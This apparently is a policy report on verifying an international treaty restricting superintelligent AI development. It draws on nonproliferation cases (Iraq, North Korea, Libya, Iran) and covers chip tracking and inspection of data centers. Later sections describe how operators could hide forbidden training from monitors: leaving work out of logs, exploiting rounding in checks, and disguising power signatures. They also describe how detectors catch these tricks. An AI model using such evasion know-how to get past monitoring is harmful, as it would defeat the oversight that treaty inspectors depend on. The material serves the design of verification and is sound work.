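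Controls of this kind make a programme slower, more expensive and more visible, but not impossible. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them for Pakistan's bomb. He and his associates then built a private business that supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya. The network bought parts instead of complete machines, spread orders over many countries, hid the real customer behind trading companies in places like Dubai, and had components made where governments weren't looking for them, including at a factory in Malaysia. Individual sales could therefore look harmless to the officials who approved them, or escape official review entirely.

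Libya, a treaty member since 1975, started buying centrifuges from Khan's network in 1997 and also bought a weapon design. In March 2003, Muammar Qaddafi's government began secret talks with Britain and the United States. American and British intelligence had penetrated the network, and that October they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy as it carried thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya. On December 19, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Within weeks, American planes were flying the most sensitive equipment to Tennessee. The IAEA Board found Libya in non-compliance in March 2004, after the important decisions had been made, and praised it for its cooperation.

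Officials in George W. Bush's administration credited the invasion of Iraq for Libya's decision. Others stress years of sanctions over the Lockerbie airliner bombing, Libya's wish to sell oil again and intermittent talks since 1999. The seizure of the ship probably helped because it made denial pointless. Libya was also far from having a bomb and had less to give up than North Korea. In 2011 NATO aircraft supported the rebels who overthrew and killed Qaddafi, and North Korean officials have cited his fate ever since as a reason to keep their weapons.

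A country that expects punishment whether or not it stops its nuclear programme has no reason to stop. Miller (2019) argues that sanctions relief should be prompt and meaningful once a country agrees to restrain its programme, and that governments should not withhold relief until the country changes its behavior on unrelated matters.

### Iran and the 2015 deal

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed a secret enrichment site at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Over the following year, inspectors found that Iran had hidden nuclear work for eighteen years, some of it using Khan's centrifuge designs. Britain, France and Germany tried to negotiate, and Iran suspended enrichment for a while. The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006, with Russia and China voting in favor. The first sanctions followed that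 December, more than four years after the exposure. The IAEA later concluded that Iran had run an organized effort to develop a nuclear explosive until the end of 2003, and that some of the work continued until 2009.

Sanctions did not stop Iran from enriching uranium. It had a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 and about 19,000 by 2013, including some in a plant under a mountain at Fordow that Western governments had exposed in 2009. But European and American sanctions had halved its oil exports, and a new president wanted relief from them.

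Under the deal of July 2015, Iran gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium, removed two thirds of its centrifuges and agreed not to enrich above 3.67% for fifteen years. It also applied the Additional Protocol. American officials estimated that its breakout time, the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, rose from two or three months to at least a year. The deal gave everybody more time to respond to what inspectors found, even though the inspectors were no faster than before. It is useful to think of arms control in general as a way to gain this time.

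Western governments wanted to be able to restore UN sanctions on Iran without Russian or Chinese consent, and Security Council resolution 2231 let them do so through a mechanism called snapback. Any party to the Iran nuclear deal could notify the Council that Iran had seriously broken it. The Council then had thirty days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it didn't, six earlier sanctions resolutions took effect again automatically. A veto normally protects the accused country, but here Britain, France or the United States could veto continued sanctions relief, and Russia and China could not block the sanctions from returning. The right to use snapback expired in October 2025.

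In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear agreement and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA kept reporting that Iran was within the limits. A reviewer in ISSF, a forum on international security, takes this as evidence of how tempting it is for a president to abandon a commitment made by a predecessor from the other party. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year, then began to exceed them. When the United States tried in 2020 to use snapback, the procedure for restoring UN sanctions, nearly every other member of the Security Council answered that it had lost the right by leaving the agreement. Iran began enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021, and by May 2025 American military intelligence estimated that it would probably need less than a week to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb.

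### Iran since June 2025

The Board's next finding of non-compliance, on June 12, 2025, concerned traces of uranium at sites that Iran had never declared, an issue much older than the 60% uranium. Inspectors had been asking about the traces for six years, since 2019, and Iran had failed to explain them. Western officials suspect that they date from the weapons programme that Iran ran until 2003, according to Hindustan Times' *UN nuclear watchdog board 'reports' Iran to the UN Security Council*.

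Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day and continued until June 24. The United States struck three of them on June 22. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's known working enrichment plants. They also stopped inspectors from visiting another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on June 13. Iran had told the IAEA about this plant on June 12, and inspectors have never seen it. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, reports that diplomats suspect it is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, but the IAEA doesn't know exactly where it is or what condition it is in.

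The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety, and on July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. On August 28, Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, the process for restoring UN sanctions, seven weeks before their right to use it expired. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on September 9 on a way to resume inspections, but the Europeans did not consider this enough. On September 19, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four of the Security Council's fifteen votes, too few to pass even without a veto. The sanctions came back on September 28.

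Snapback restored the sanctions within a month, as its designers intended, despite the opposition of two permanent members of the Security Council, but it did not bring the inspectors back. Russia and China declared the return of the sanctions invalid and refused to apply them, and China buys most of Iran's oil. Iran had also already been under American sanctions for seven years. On November 20 the IAEA Board demanded a full account of the uranium, by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions, as Radio Farda reported. Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day, according to an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak.

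Iran's new war with Israel and the United States began on February 28, 2026. During its first weeks, Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* reported that the attackers had hit Natanz again and fired at the area around the Bushehr nuclear power plant at least three times. Fighting still flared up in September, when American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan.

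On September 9, 2026, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the non-compliance it had found fifteen months earlier. This required a separate resolution, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The vote was 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China, which had supported the 2006 referral, voted against this one, as did Niger. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China can block any new measure. In October, the two countries also voted against putting the matter on the Council's agenda, but they lost.

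As of the IAEA's November 13 report, inspectors had access only to Bushehr, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency says it can't rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. This contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, so it is usually estimated to be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, but no inspector has checked the stock since June 2025, although the agency's standards call for monthly checks of such material.

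Iran is still a member of the NPT. Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026) reported that lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill on March 28, when parliament was not sitting because of the war. Lawmakers submitted another after the September referral. On November 23, Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said parliament would pass such a law as soon as the country's leadership decided to leave, the Bulgarian site Vesti reported. The government says its policy of not building nuclear weapons is unchanged.

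One of the lawmakers complained that the treaty had "neither protected our country from attacks by nuclear powers nor prevented repeated strikes". This argument is self-serving, given how long Iran deceived the inspectors, but other governments will also see that they have less reason to let inspectors in if members that do so are bombed anyway.

### Do sanctions work?

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that sanctions have most of their effect as a threat, before anyone imposes them, so looking only at countries under sanctions is misleading. Taken alone, these four countries make sanctions look useless against a government that has made up its mind.

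Suppose twenty governments are tempted to build nuclear weapons. Fifteen depend on American trade and protection, and drop the idea when Washington threatens to cut them off. The other five go ahead and continue despite sanctions. A study of only the sanctioned countries would suffer from a selection effect. It would find that sanctions failed in all five cases, even though the threat stopped the other fifteen governments.

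Miller tested the idea using data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions, and detailed studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that since the late 1970s, when the US Congress made sanctions a credible threat, they had failed to halt programmes already running but had deterred other countries from starting one. The countries that held back were those that depended more on the United States. According to Brown University's profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have since.

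That drop alone doesn't prove his case, because supplier controls tightened, most countries joined the NPT, and the Cold War ended at about the same time. The link with dependence is better evidence, though dependent countries often have an American promise of protection, which gives them less need for a bomb. South Korea and Taiwan don't separate the two explanations very well, since Washington could threaten to withdraw its protection as well as its money. Both had already started work when American pressure made them stop, so threats can evidently reverse a young programme.

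If Miller is right, the threat of sanctions would keep many middle powers from defecting from a superintelligence treaty. It would be least effective against the United States and China, neither of which depends on another country as much as South Korea depended on the United States in the 1970s.

### Do strikes work?

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, and Iraq never got the bomb. People who favor preventive strikes often point to this case, but the attack may have spurred Iraq's weapons effort. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources that became available after 2003 and concluded that Iraq had been drifting towards the option of a weapon but had no dedicated weapons programme before the attack. Saddam Hussein secretly set one up afterwards, with far more money and people. One much-quoted estimate has the staff growing from about 400 to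 7,000.

The strike did force Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which was harder and slower. But the new programme was hidden from inspectors, and by 1991 it had brought Iraq close to being able to build a weapon. Braut-Hegghammer can't show what Saddam would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone, and he might have ordered a bomb anyway. Her evidence is still strong enough that Osirak shouldn't count as a clear success.

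Israel's 2007 attack on a reactor that Syria was secretly building is a better example for supporters of military strikes. Syria never rebuilt the reactor, and if it had survived, the civil war might have left it in the hands of the Islamic State group. It was a single large, fragile target that Syria had little ability to replace. In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann studied attacks on nuclear facilities from the Allied raids on German heavy-water production in Norway in the Second World War to the 2007 strike. They found that attacks had sometimes delayed a programme, but far from reliably. Many of the attacks also took place during wars that were already under way, so it is hard to separate the effect of the bombing from the effect of losing the war.

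Iran since 2025 does not yet fit either pattern. The strikes severely damaged its enrichment plants, and its foreign minister said in November 2025 that the country was no longer enriching any uranium. This set back a country that had been perhaps a week from having enough material for a bomb. But the strikes also caused the IAEA to lose track of the uranium, and neither they nor a second war has brought it back under inspection. Bombing a building does not show what was moved out of it beforehand. Perry World House concluded this November that the attempt to destroy the programme and force Iran to negotiate it away had not succeeded so far.

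### Comparing the cases

Iran appears twice in the table because the exposure of 2002 and the dispute since 2019 led to separate findings.

| Case | Who detected it | Time to a formal finding | What others did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Inspectors after the Gulf War, with tips from defectors and satellites | About 10 years after the secret work began | War over Kuwait, sanctions, forced dismantling | Programme ended in 1991; invasion in 2003 on false claims |
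| North Korea | IAEA laboratories and American satellites | Under a year after inspections began | A freeze in exchange for aid; UN sanctions after the first test | Left the NPT in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Libya | American and British intelligence | Under 3 months after Libya confessed, about 7 years after it bought its first centrifuges | Seizure of a shipment, secret talks, relief from sanctions | Gave up its equipment in 2004 |
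| Iran, from 2002 | An exile group, then inspectors | 3 years after the exposure | UN and Western sanctions, then the 2015 deal | Iran kept to the main limits until 2019, a year after the United States left |
| Iran, from 2019 | Inspectors' samples | 6 years after the first questions | Airstrikes, snapback, a second war | Unresolved; nobody can verify the stock |

The speed of the formal finding made little difference to the outcome. North Korea built the bomb even though the Board caught it within a year, while Iraq deceived inspectors for a decade and lost its programme because it had lost a war. The first discoveries in Iraq, in Libya and in Iran in 2002 came through defectors, exiles, spies and a ceasefire rather than routine inspections. This suggests that a superintelligence treaty would need ways to receive and check outside tips as well as monitors in data centers.

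These four cases can't show which response works best, because other governments combined threats, sanctions, offers and force in nearly every one. Judgments of success also changed over time. Libya was considered a diplomatic success in 2004, but by 2011 it had become a warning to other governments about disarming, and the 2015 Iran deal looked different after the United States withdrew in 2018. The sample leaves out any country that cheated without being caught, which would make inspections look more effective than they are. It also leaves out countries that never tried to cheat because they expected to be caught, which has the opposite effect.

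None of the four was a great power either. The treaty's rules against acquiring nuclear weapons don't apply to the United States or China, so neither has ever faced a finding like the ones against Iraq and Iran. All four programmes were also slow. North Korea first tested a weapon thirteen years after the Board's finding, which gave other governments time for two failed rounds of diplomacy and could have allowed several more.

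## Could AI chips be tracked from the factory to the data center?

Nuclear inspectors count uranium and plutonium because a nuclear bomb requires one or the other. The nearest equivalent in AI is the specialized chip. Monitors could probably track new AI chips quite well, since nearly all of them pass through a handful of factories. The millions of chips that companies have already bought would be harder to track, and smugglers have moved some of them to places where nobody counts them. A register of chips would also become less effective as algorithms improved, because developers could do more with fewer chips.

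### Along the supply chain

Making an AI chip starts with a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes all of them. Inspectors could keep a list of every EUV machine and check that each one is where its owner says it is. ASML's own staff service the machines, so they would probably notice if one went missing.

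The next stage is the chip factory. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC of Taiwan made around 90% of the most advanced processors in 2025, and most AI chips came from a process that probably only two or three plants could run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, counted fewer than 20 factories worldwide making cutting-edge AI chips. Inspectors could count the wafers going in and the chips coming out. Some chips on every wafer are defective, so inspectors would also have to watch those being destroyed. Under the MIRI draft, a defective chip counts as a working one until somebody certifies its destruction.

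Taiwan could hardly sign a treaty as a state alongside China, which claims it as a province. It isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty either, but the IAEA still inspects its nuclear plants under a three-way agreement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest copying that arrangement.

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep them busy. Two or three companies, mostly South Korean, dominate this market. Each model of AI chip uses a fixed number of stacks, so inspectors could check the processor count against memory shipments. If a factory hid a tenth of its processors, a tenth of the memory shipped to it would be unaccounted for.

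Packaging plants then join the processor and memory into one unit and test it. TSMC does some of this work, and outside contractors do the rest. These plants are a good place to log each chip's serial number and start a record of it, because the finished product is easy to recognize. An AI chip has far more high-bandwidth memory than a phone chip and has circuits designed for multiplying matrices. Nobody could tell the two apart from outside a closed truck, though. Under a 1987 missile treaty, inspectors at factory gates weighed or x-rayed departing vehicles, but Scher and colleagues think monitoring chip production would be more complicated.

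Many more companies handle the chips after packaging. Dell, HPE, Supermicro, Lenovo and others build them into servers, which may go through a distributor and a reseller before they reach a data center. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner (2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*) that each transaction creates an opportunity for smuggling. Monitors would have to match serial numbers at every sale, and again when technicians install the servers.

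### Registering new chips and finding old ones

Under the MIRI draft, monitors would follow each new chip until it reached a declared facility. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could sell chips to one another as long as they recorded the sales, but selling chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the US and Chinese governments. The rule for equipment is stricter because a factory can keep producing chips for years after its owner leaves the treaty. The two governments could also cap annual chip production to prevent anyone from stockpiling chips for a breakout.

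Each member would have 120 days to register its covered chip clusters, meaning any set of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in the same building would count as a covered cluster. The register would list each cluster's location, chips, serial numbers and network connections, and members would update it every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval.

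Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors visit each declared data center and check a random sample of chips against the register. Sampling is good at detecting large losses. If 100 of 10,000 registered chips are missing, a random check of about 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 16 are missing, the same chance requires about 1,700 checks, though such a small loss matters much less. Where visits would be too infrequent, Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras and guarded perimeters.

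Checking a sample of registered chips cannot reveal unregistered ones, so governments would also have to find the chips that companies bought before the treaty. They could demand several years of sales records from manufacturers, interview the technicians who build data centers, and pay owners to hand over small clusters. Scher and colleagues would also have governments buy broken chips so that nobody could repair them. They expect governments to find the biggest clusters first. Their times below assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of the chips' top speed.

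| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, monitors would reach each size at about the time a cluster that big could finish a forbidden training run begun on the first day, which leaves almost no room for delay. The schedule also conflicts with the treaty text. Members have 120 days to register every covered cluster, but Scher and colleagues expect the smallest clusters to take up to two years.

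Scher and colleagues argue that old chips matter even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. The danger should shrink a little with time, since AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years. But a government that wanted a secret reserve could keep its chips running long after a commercial owner would have replaced them.

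### How many chips are there, and how many are missing?

The research organization Epoch AI put the world's AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports that Stanford University's AI Index gave a figure of 17.1 million for early 2026, with capacity growing 3.3-fold a year. These figures rest on company accounts and analysts' estimates, because manufacturers often don't disclose how many chips they sell.

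Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the AI chip stock's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, but its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1), according to Epoch estimates in iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Newer chips have improved more in memory and communication than in raw speed. The MIRI draft counts H100-equivalents by speed, with a separate limit on memory, so a treaty could underestimate how useful the newest chips are for running AI. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold to 3.3-fold a year, it would reach roughly 35 to 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

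A register that covered 99% of 15 million H100-equivalents would miss 150,000. Running together at 40% of their top speed, these could perform 10^24 FLOP in under five hours.

Smugglers have already moved more chips than that. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that between 100,000 and a million H100s had probably entered China illegally. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 alone, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed over ten smuggling schemes, but these give only a minimum, and researchers have to guess how much smuggling went undetected. The true total would be twice what investigators have found if half of all smuggling is hidden, and ten times if 90% is.

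Hundreds of thousands of the world's most closely controlled chips got past the American government. They may be spread among many buyers, and most smugglers presumably want to make money rather than build a superintelligence, but a treaty's monitors would face the same difficulty in tracking chips.

### Can a chip report where it is?

The US Commerce Department enforces export controls with license records, intelligence, tips from industry and visits to foreign buyers. Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues compared several ways to check where a chip ends up, including video inspections, satellite positioning and inventory software. They found that only physical inspections and a method based on timing signals were accurate, secure, verifiable and repeatable enough.

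In the timing method, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a millisecond came from at most 150 kilometers away. A slow reply shows much less, because the network may be congested. CSET simulated more than ten million scenarios, and in every one the timing method found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did. The researchers still see serious limits to the timing method and would use inspections to follow up suspicious results.

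The method also depends on a secret key that proves which chip is responding. Some existing chips, including the H100, have such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would be safe from a powerful government that had the chip. In 2024 they estimated that a secure version was at least two years away. They thought it might be quicker to attach a separate secure processor to existing chips, inside a case that reveals or responds to tampering, but someone would first have to find the chips.

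Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 proposed hardware mechanisms and concluded that the ones a treaty needs most, such as meters built into chips, are the least developed. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. He also argues that governments shouldn't insist on tamper-proof hardware, since nuclear inspectors use seals that reveal tampering but don't prevent it.

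American legislation is advancing faster than this hardware is developing. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking required by the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use software that verifies where their chips are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covered just over 100,000 processors, a tiny part of the world's stock.

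Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defense bill, which had not yet passed. The Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version gave the department up to a year and accepted "periodic" audits. These need not be a surprise, and she is right that an owner who knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it.

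A separate Commerce Department rule, released on November 16, deals with companies that rent chips instead of buying them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if they know the data center gives a company based in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. By the MIRI draft's conversion, that amount equals about 758 H100s, or 47 times the draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster. At 40% of top speed, 758 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

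All these measures are meant to keep American technology away from China. A treaty would also have to cover chips inside the United States and chips that China makes for itself. Beijing would hardly trust location reports from software that an American company writes and American officials audit, nor would Washington trust a Chinese version. Both governments would need to check the design for back doors, which would add to the delay.

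### How long does a 16-chip limit last?

The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored because they should be too slow to train a dangerous model. At 40% of top speed, a reasonable assumption for real training, the calculation is:

16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second

10^24 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

Scher and colleagues arrive at two years because they assume 50% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. Either way, few people would choose to train a model like this.

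But better algorithms would let the same chips reach the same capability sooner. The table uses the historical rate, a threefold yearly reduction in the compute needed, and a hypothetical sixfold rate to show the effect of faster progress.

| Years of further progress | Time at threefold a year | Time at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 1 | 20 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 7 months | 7 weeks |
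| 3 | 68 days | 8 days |

The treaty's technical agency could tighten the limits, but halving the cluster limit to eight chips would offset less than eight months of progress at the threefold rate, and less than five months at the sixfold rate. Monitors would also have to find many more clusters, each easier to hide.

The draft's restrictions on research aim to prevent this. They cover work on more efficient chips partly because a data center that uses less electricity is easier to conceal. Scher and colleagues think governments could monitor the researchers, since the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be essential. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organizations. But around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. American law has restricted nuclear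 weapons research since 1946, but the courts have never settled whether the government can constitutionally declare privately developed ideas secret.

Neither rate is very reliable. The threefold figure is an average over years in which companies could experiment freely. A ban would presumably slow progress, but nobody knows by how much. Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced a 7.2-fold saving on its own. Another jump like that would cut the five years to a little over eight months, perhaps with no warning. And if AI systems took over much of the research themselves, the historical average would be of little use for predicting future progress.

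### What weakens the chokepoint?

Tracking depends on a few companies making nearly all the chips. American export controls keep ASML's EUV machines out of China, but China's growing chip industry, whose best-known designer is Huawei, makes AI chips without them. The proposed Match Act would press the Netherlands and Japan to further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, which its supporters say could hold China back, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The proposal also gives China another reason to learn to make the equipment itself.

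If China joined the treaty, inspectors could count chips in its factories as they would at TSMC. But if China had its own supply chain, other members would lose leverage over it, because it could leave the treaty and keep making chips. It would have trouble expanding its stock after leaving if it still depended on foreign equipment. Ansari warns that a few companies may control production for only about as long as it takes to develop the monitoring hardware.

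Outsiders don't know how much computing power China has now. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips rented abroad, and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. In ChinaTalk's follow-up, Nick Corvino started from the work that Chinese AI systems do and got nearly the same number without knowing the first result. But the match depends on his assumption that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment, which he used to scale up a minimum need of about 558,000 H100-equivalents. His plausible range of 10% to 30% would give anything from 1.9 to 5.6 million. If China declared 2.3 million, these estimates could not show whether it had left out half a million.

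Another problem is that researchers are getting better at spreading large training runs, which used to need thousands of chips in one place, over distant sites. Scher and Thiergart worry that several data centers with around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. The MIRI draft would therefore count separate machines as one cluster if they are networked to work together. Inspectors could see that two sites had a fast connection, but it would be harder to prove that many sites with slower connections were part of the same project.

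Consumer hardware is the most distant threat and perhaps the hardest to address. Factories make gaming processors in huge numbers, and no clear technical line separates them from AI chips. On the draft's assumptions, a single H100-equivalent would need 32 years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but three years of threefold annual progress would cut the time needed for the same capability to about 14 months. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring ordinary people's computers would be wrong and may not be possible.

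### Are chips easier to count than plutonium?

In some ways, AI chips could be tracked more easily than nuclear material. Each chip is a single object with a serial number, while plutonium passes through factories as liquids and powders that nobody can measure exactly. Chips wear out or become obsolete within years, while half of any stock of plutonium-239 remains after 24,000 years. A government seeking its own supply for the first time would also find it harder to manufacture AI chips than to mine uranium.

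A lost chip is much harder to recognize, though. It gives off no radiation and looks like other computer equipment from any distance. Thousands of companies own AI chips and use them for legal work every day, and a foreign customer can use one remotely.

The number of chips that matters also changes over time. The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium has stayed at 8 kilograms because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. For chips, one could set the equivalent at the number that would reach 10^24 FLOP in a month, about 1,000 H100s at 40% utilization. That is already one part in 15,000 of the stock of early 2026. After three years of threefold progress a year, about 36 would produce the same capability.

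A full count would also miss forbidden work done on chips that never leave the data center. Plutonium used in a bomb is missing from the store when inspectors check it, but a chip used for forbidden work overnight is still in its rack the next morning, with its seal intact.

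## Could inspectors tell what a declared data center is being used for?

The MIRI draft restricts training models but allows running them, and the same chips can do both. To tell whether the owner of a declared data center was complying, inspectors would have to find out what its chips were doing. They could read the code and examine the models, but few owners would let a rival's inspectors see their code, data or model weights (parameters).

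Inspectors could partly determine what a declared data center is being used for today if they lived on site and the host disclosed a great deal. Nobody has demonstrated that they could do so without exposing the host's secrets if its government were determined to deceive them. The best published tests cover either a single chip or a simulated data center.

### How much work could go unexplained?

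*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organization RAND, describes two tasks for inspectors at a known data center. They have to confirm that the declared work is what the owner says it is, and that the chips did nothing else. For the second task, the owner would log every job and the inspectors would check the log. The chip time left unexplained would have to be too little to carry out a violation.

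Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their top speed perform about 10^25 operations in 30 days, ten times the MIRI draft's limit for a training run. A run at that limit would take up a tenth of the month's work, so inspectors who could explain only 85% of the work could miss one. If the owner spread the run over a year, it would take up 0.8% of the site's work, or 0.08% at a site with 100,000 chips. Inspectors therefore have to account for a larger share of the work at larger sites.

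### What can people on site see?

Resident inspectors and cameras can confirm that the chips stay where the register lists them, and that nobody has added machines, run new cables or opened a sealed device. They can't see what the chips are computing, so a technician training a banned model would look the same on camera as one running a chatbot.

Inspectors could also interview the staff, and governments could protect and reward whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues like these methods because they need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. Misusing an existing cluster may take far fewer accomplices than building a secret one.

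Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors who are allowed to read the training code on site don't need a special chip to report on it. Granting such access is probably the quickest way to a verified treaty and also the one rival governments would resist most.

### Checking a sample of the log

An owner could prove much of its log without publishing it. Suppose a company declares that it spent March training a small, permitted model. During the run, its machines regularly save a copy of the model and a note of which data they used next. For each copy, the company gives the inspectors a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file. The hash doesn't reveal the model, but altering the file later would change its hash.

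In April the inspectors pick a few stretches of the run at random. The company sends the saved copies, code and data for those stretches to a neutral data center that both sides built and guard together. Machines there check the hashes, repeat the calculation and compare the result with the next saved copy. The inspectors learn only whether the results matched. They could check inference similarly, by repeating a sample of the requests a model had answered. Chips can round numbers slightly differently each time, so the comparison must allow small differences, which a cheat would try to exploit.

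If a share f of the logged work is forbidden and the inspectors check n random samples, the chance that at least one sample hits forbidden work is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the work is forbidden, the chance that at least one of 300 random samples catches it is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The table shows how many samples would give a 95% chance of catching a run of 10^24 FLOP.

| Where the run hides | Forbidden share of the work | Samples needed |
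|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s over a month | 9.8% | 30 |
| 10,000 H100s over a year | 0.8% | 370 |
| 100,000 H100s over a year | 0.08% | 3,700 |

Even the last figure is small. If each sample meant rerunning one hour of one chip's work, the neutral data center would use 3,700 chip-hours to check a site that had used 876 million.

The formula understates the difficulty because it assumes that the forbidden work is in the log. A cheat would more likely leave it out and declare the chips idle. The inspectors also have to choose samples independently and at random after the owner has handed over the hashes, and each check has to recognize any forbidden work it hits. If checks did so only half the time, the chance of detection in the 300-sample example would fall from 95% to 78%. No number of samples would expose a disguise that always worked, and Baker and colleagues list the detection of code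 written to fool such checks as an unsolved problem. If one check in a thousand wrongly reported a mismatch, 3,700 checks a year would also produce three or four false accusations.

### Power meters and network taps

To catch work that an owner leaves out of its log, inspectors need an independent sign of what the chips are doing. Electricity use is a promising one because inspectors can measure it from outside the chip.

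For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200, a close relative of the H100, and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. From five seconds of these recordings, their software told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. One way of disguising the workload cut detection to between 48% and 88%, but a second test restored it to at least 98%.

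That method depends on examples of cheating, and inspectors may not think of every trick. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work, so that it flags anything unfamiliar. On one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. It also caught all 188 episodes of training inserted into ordinary inference, typically within three seconds.

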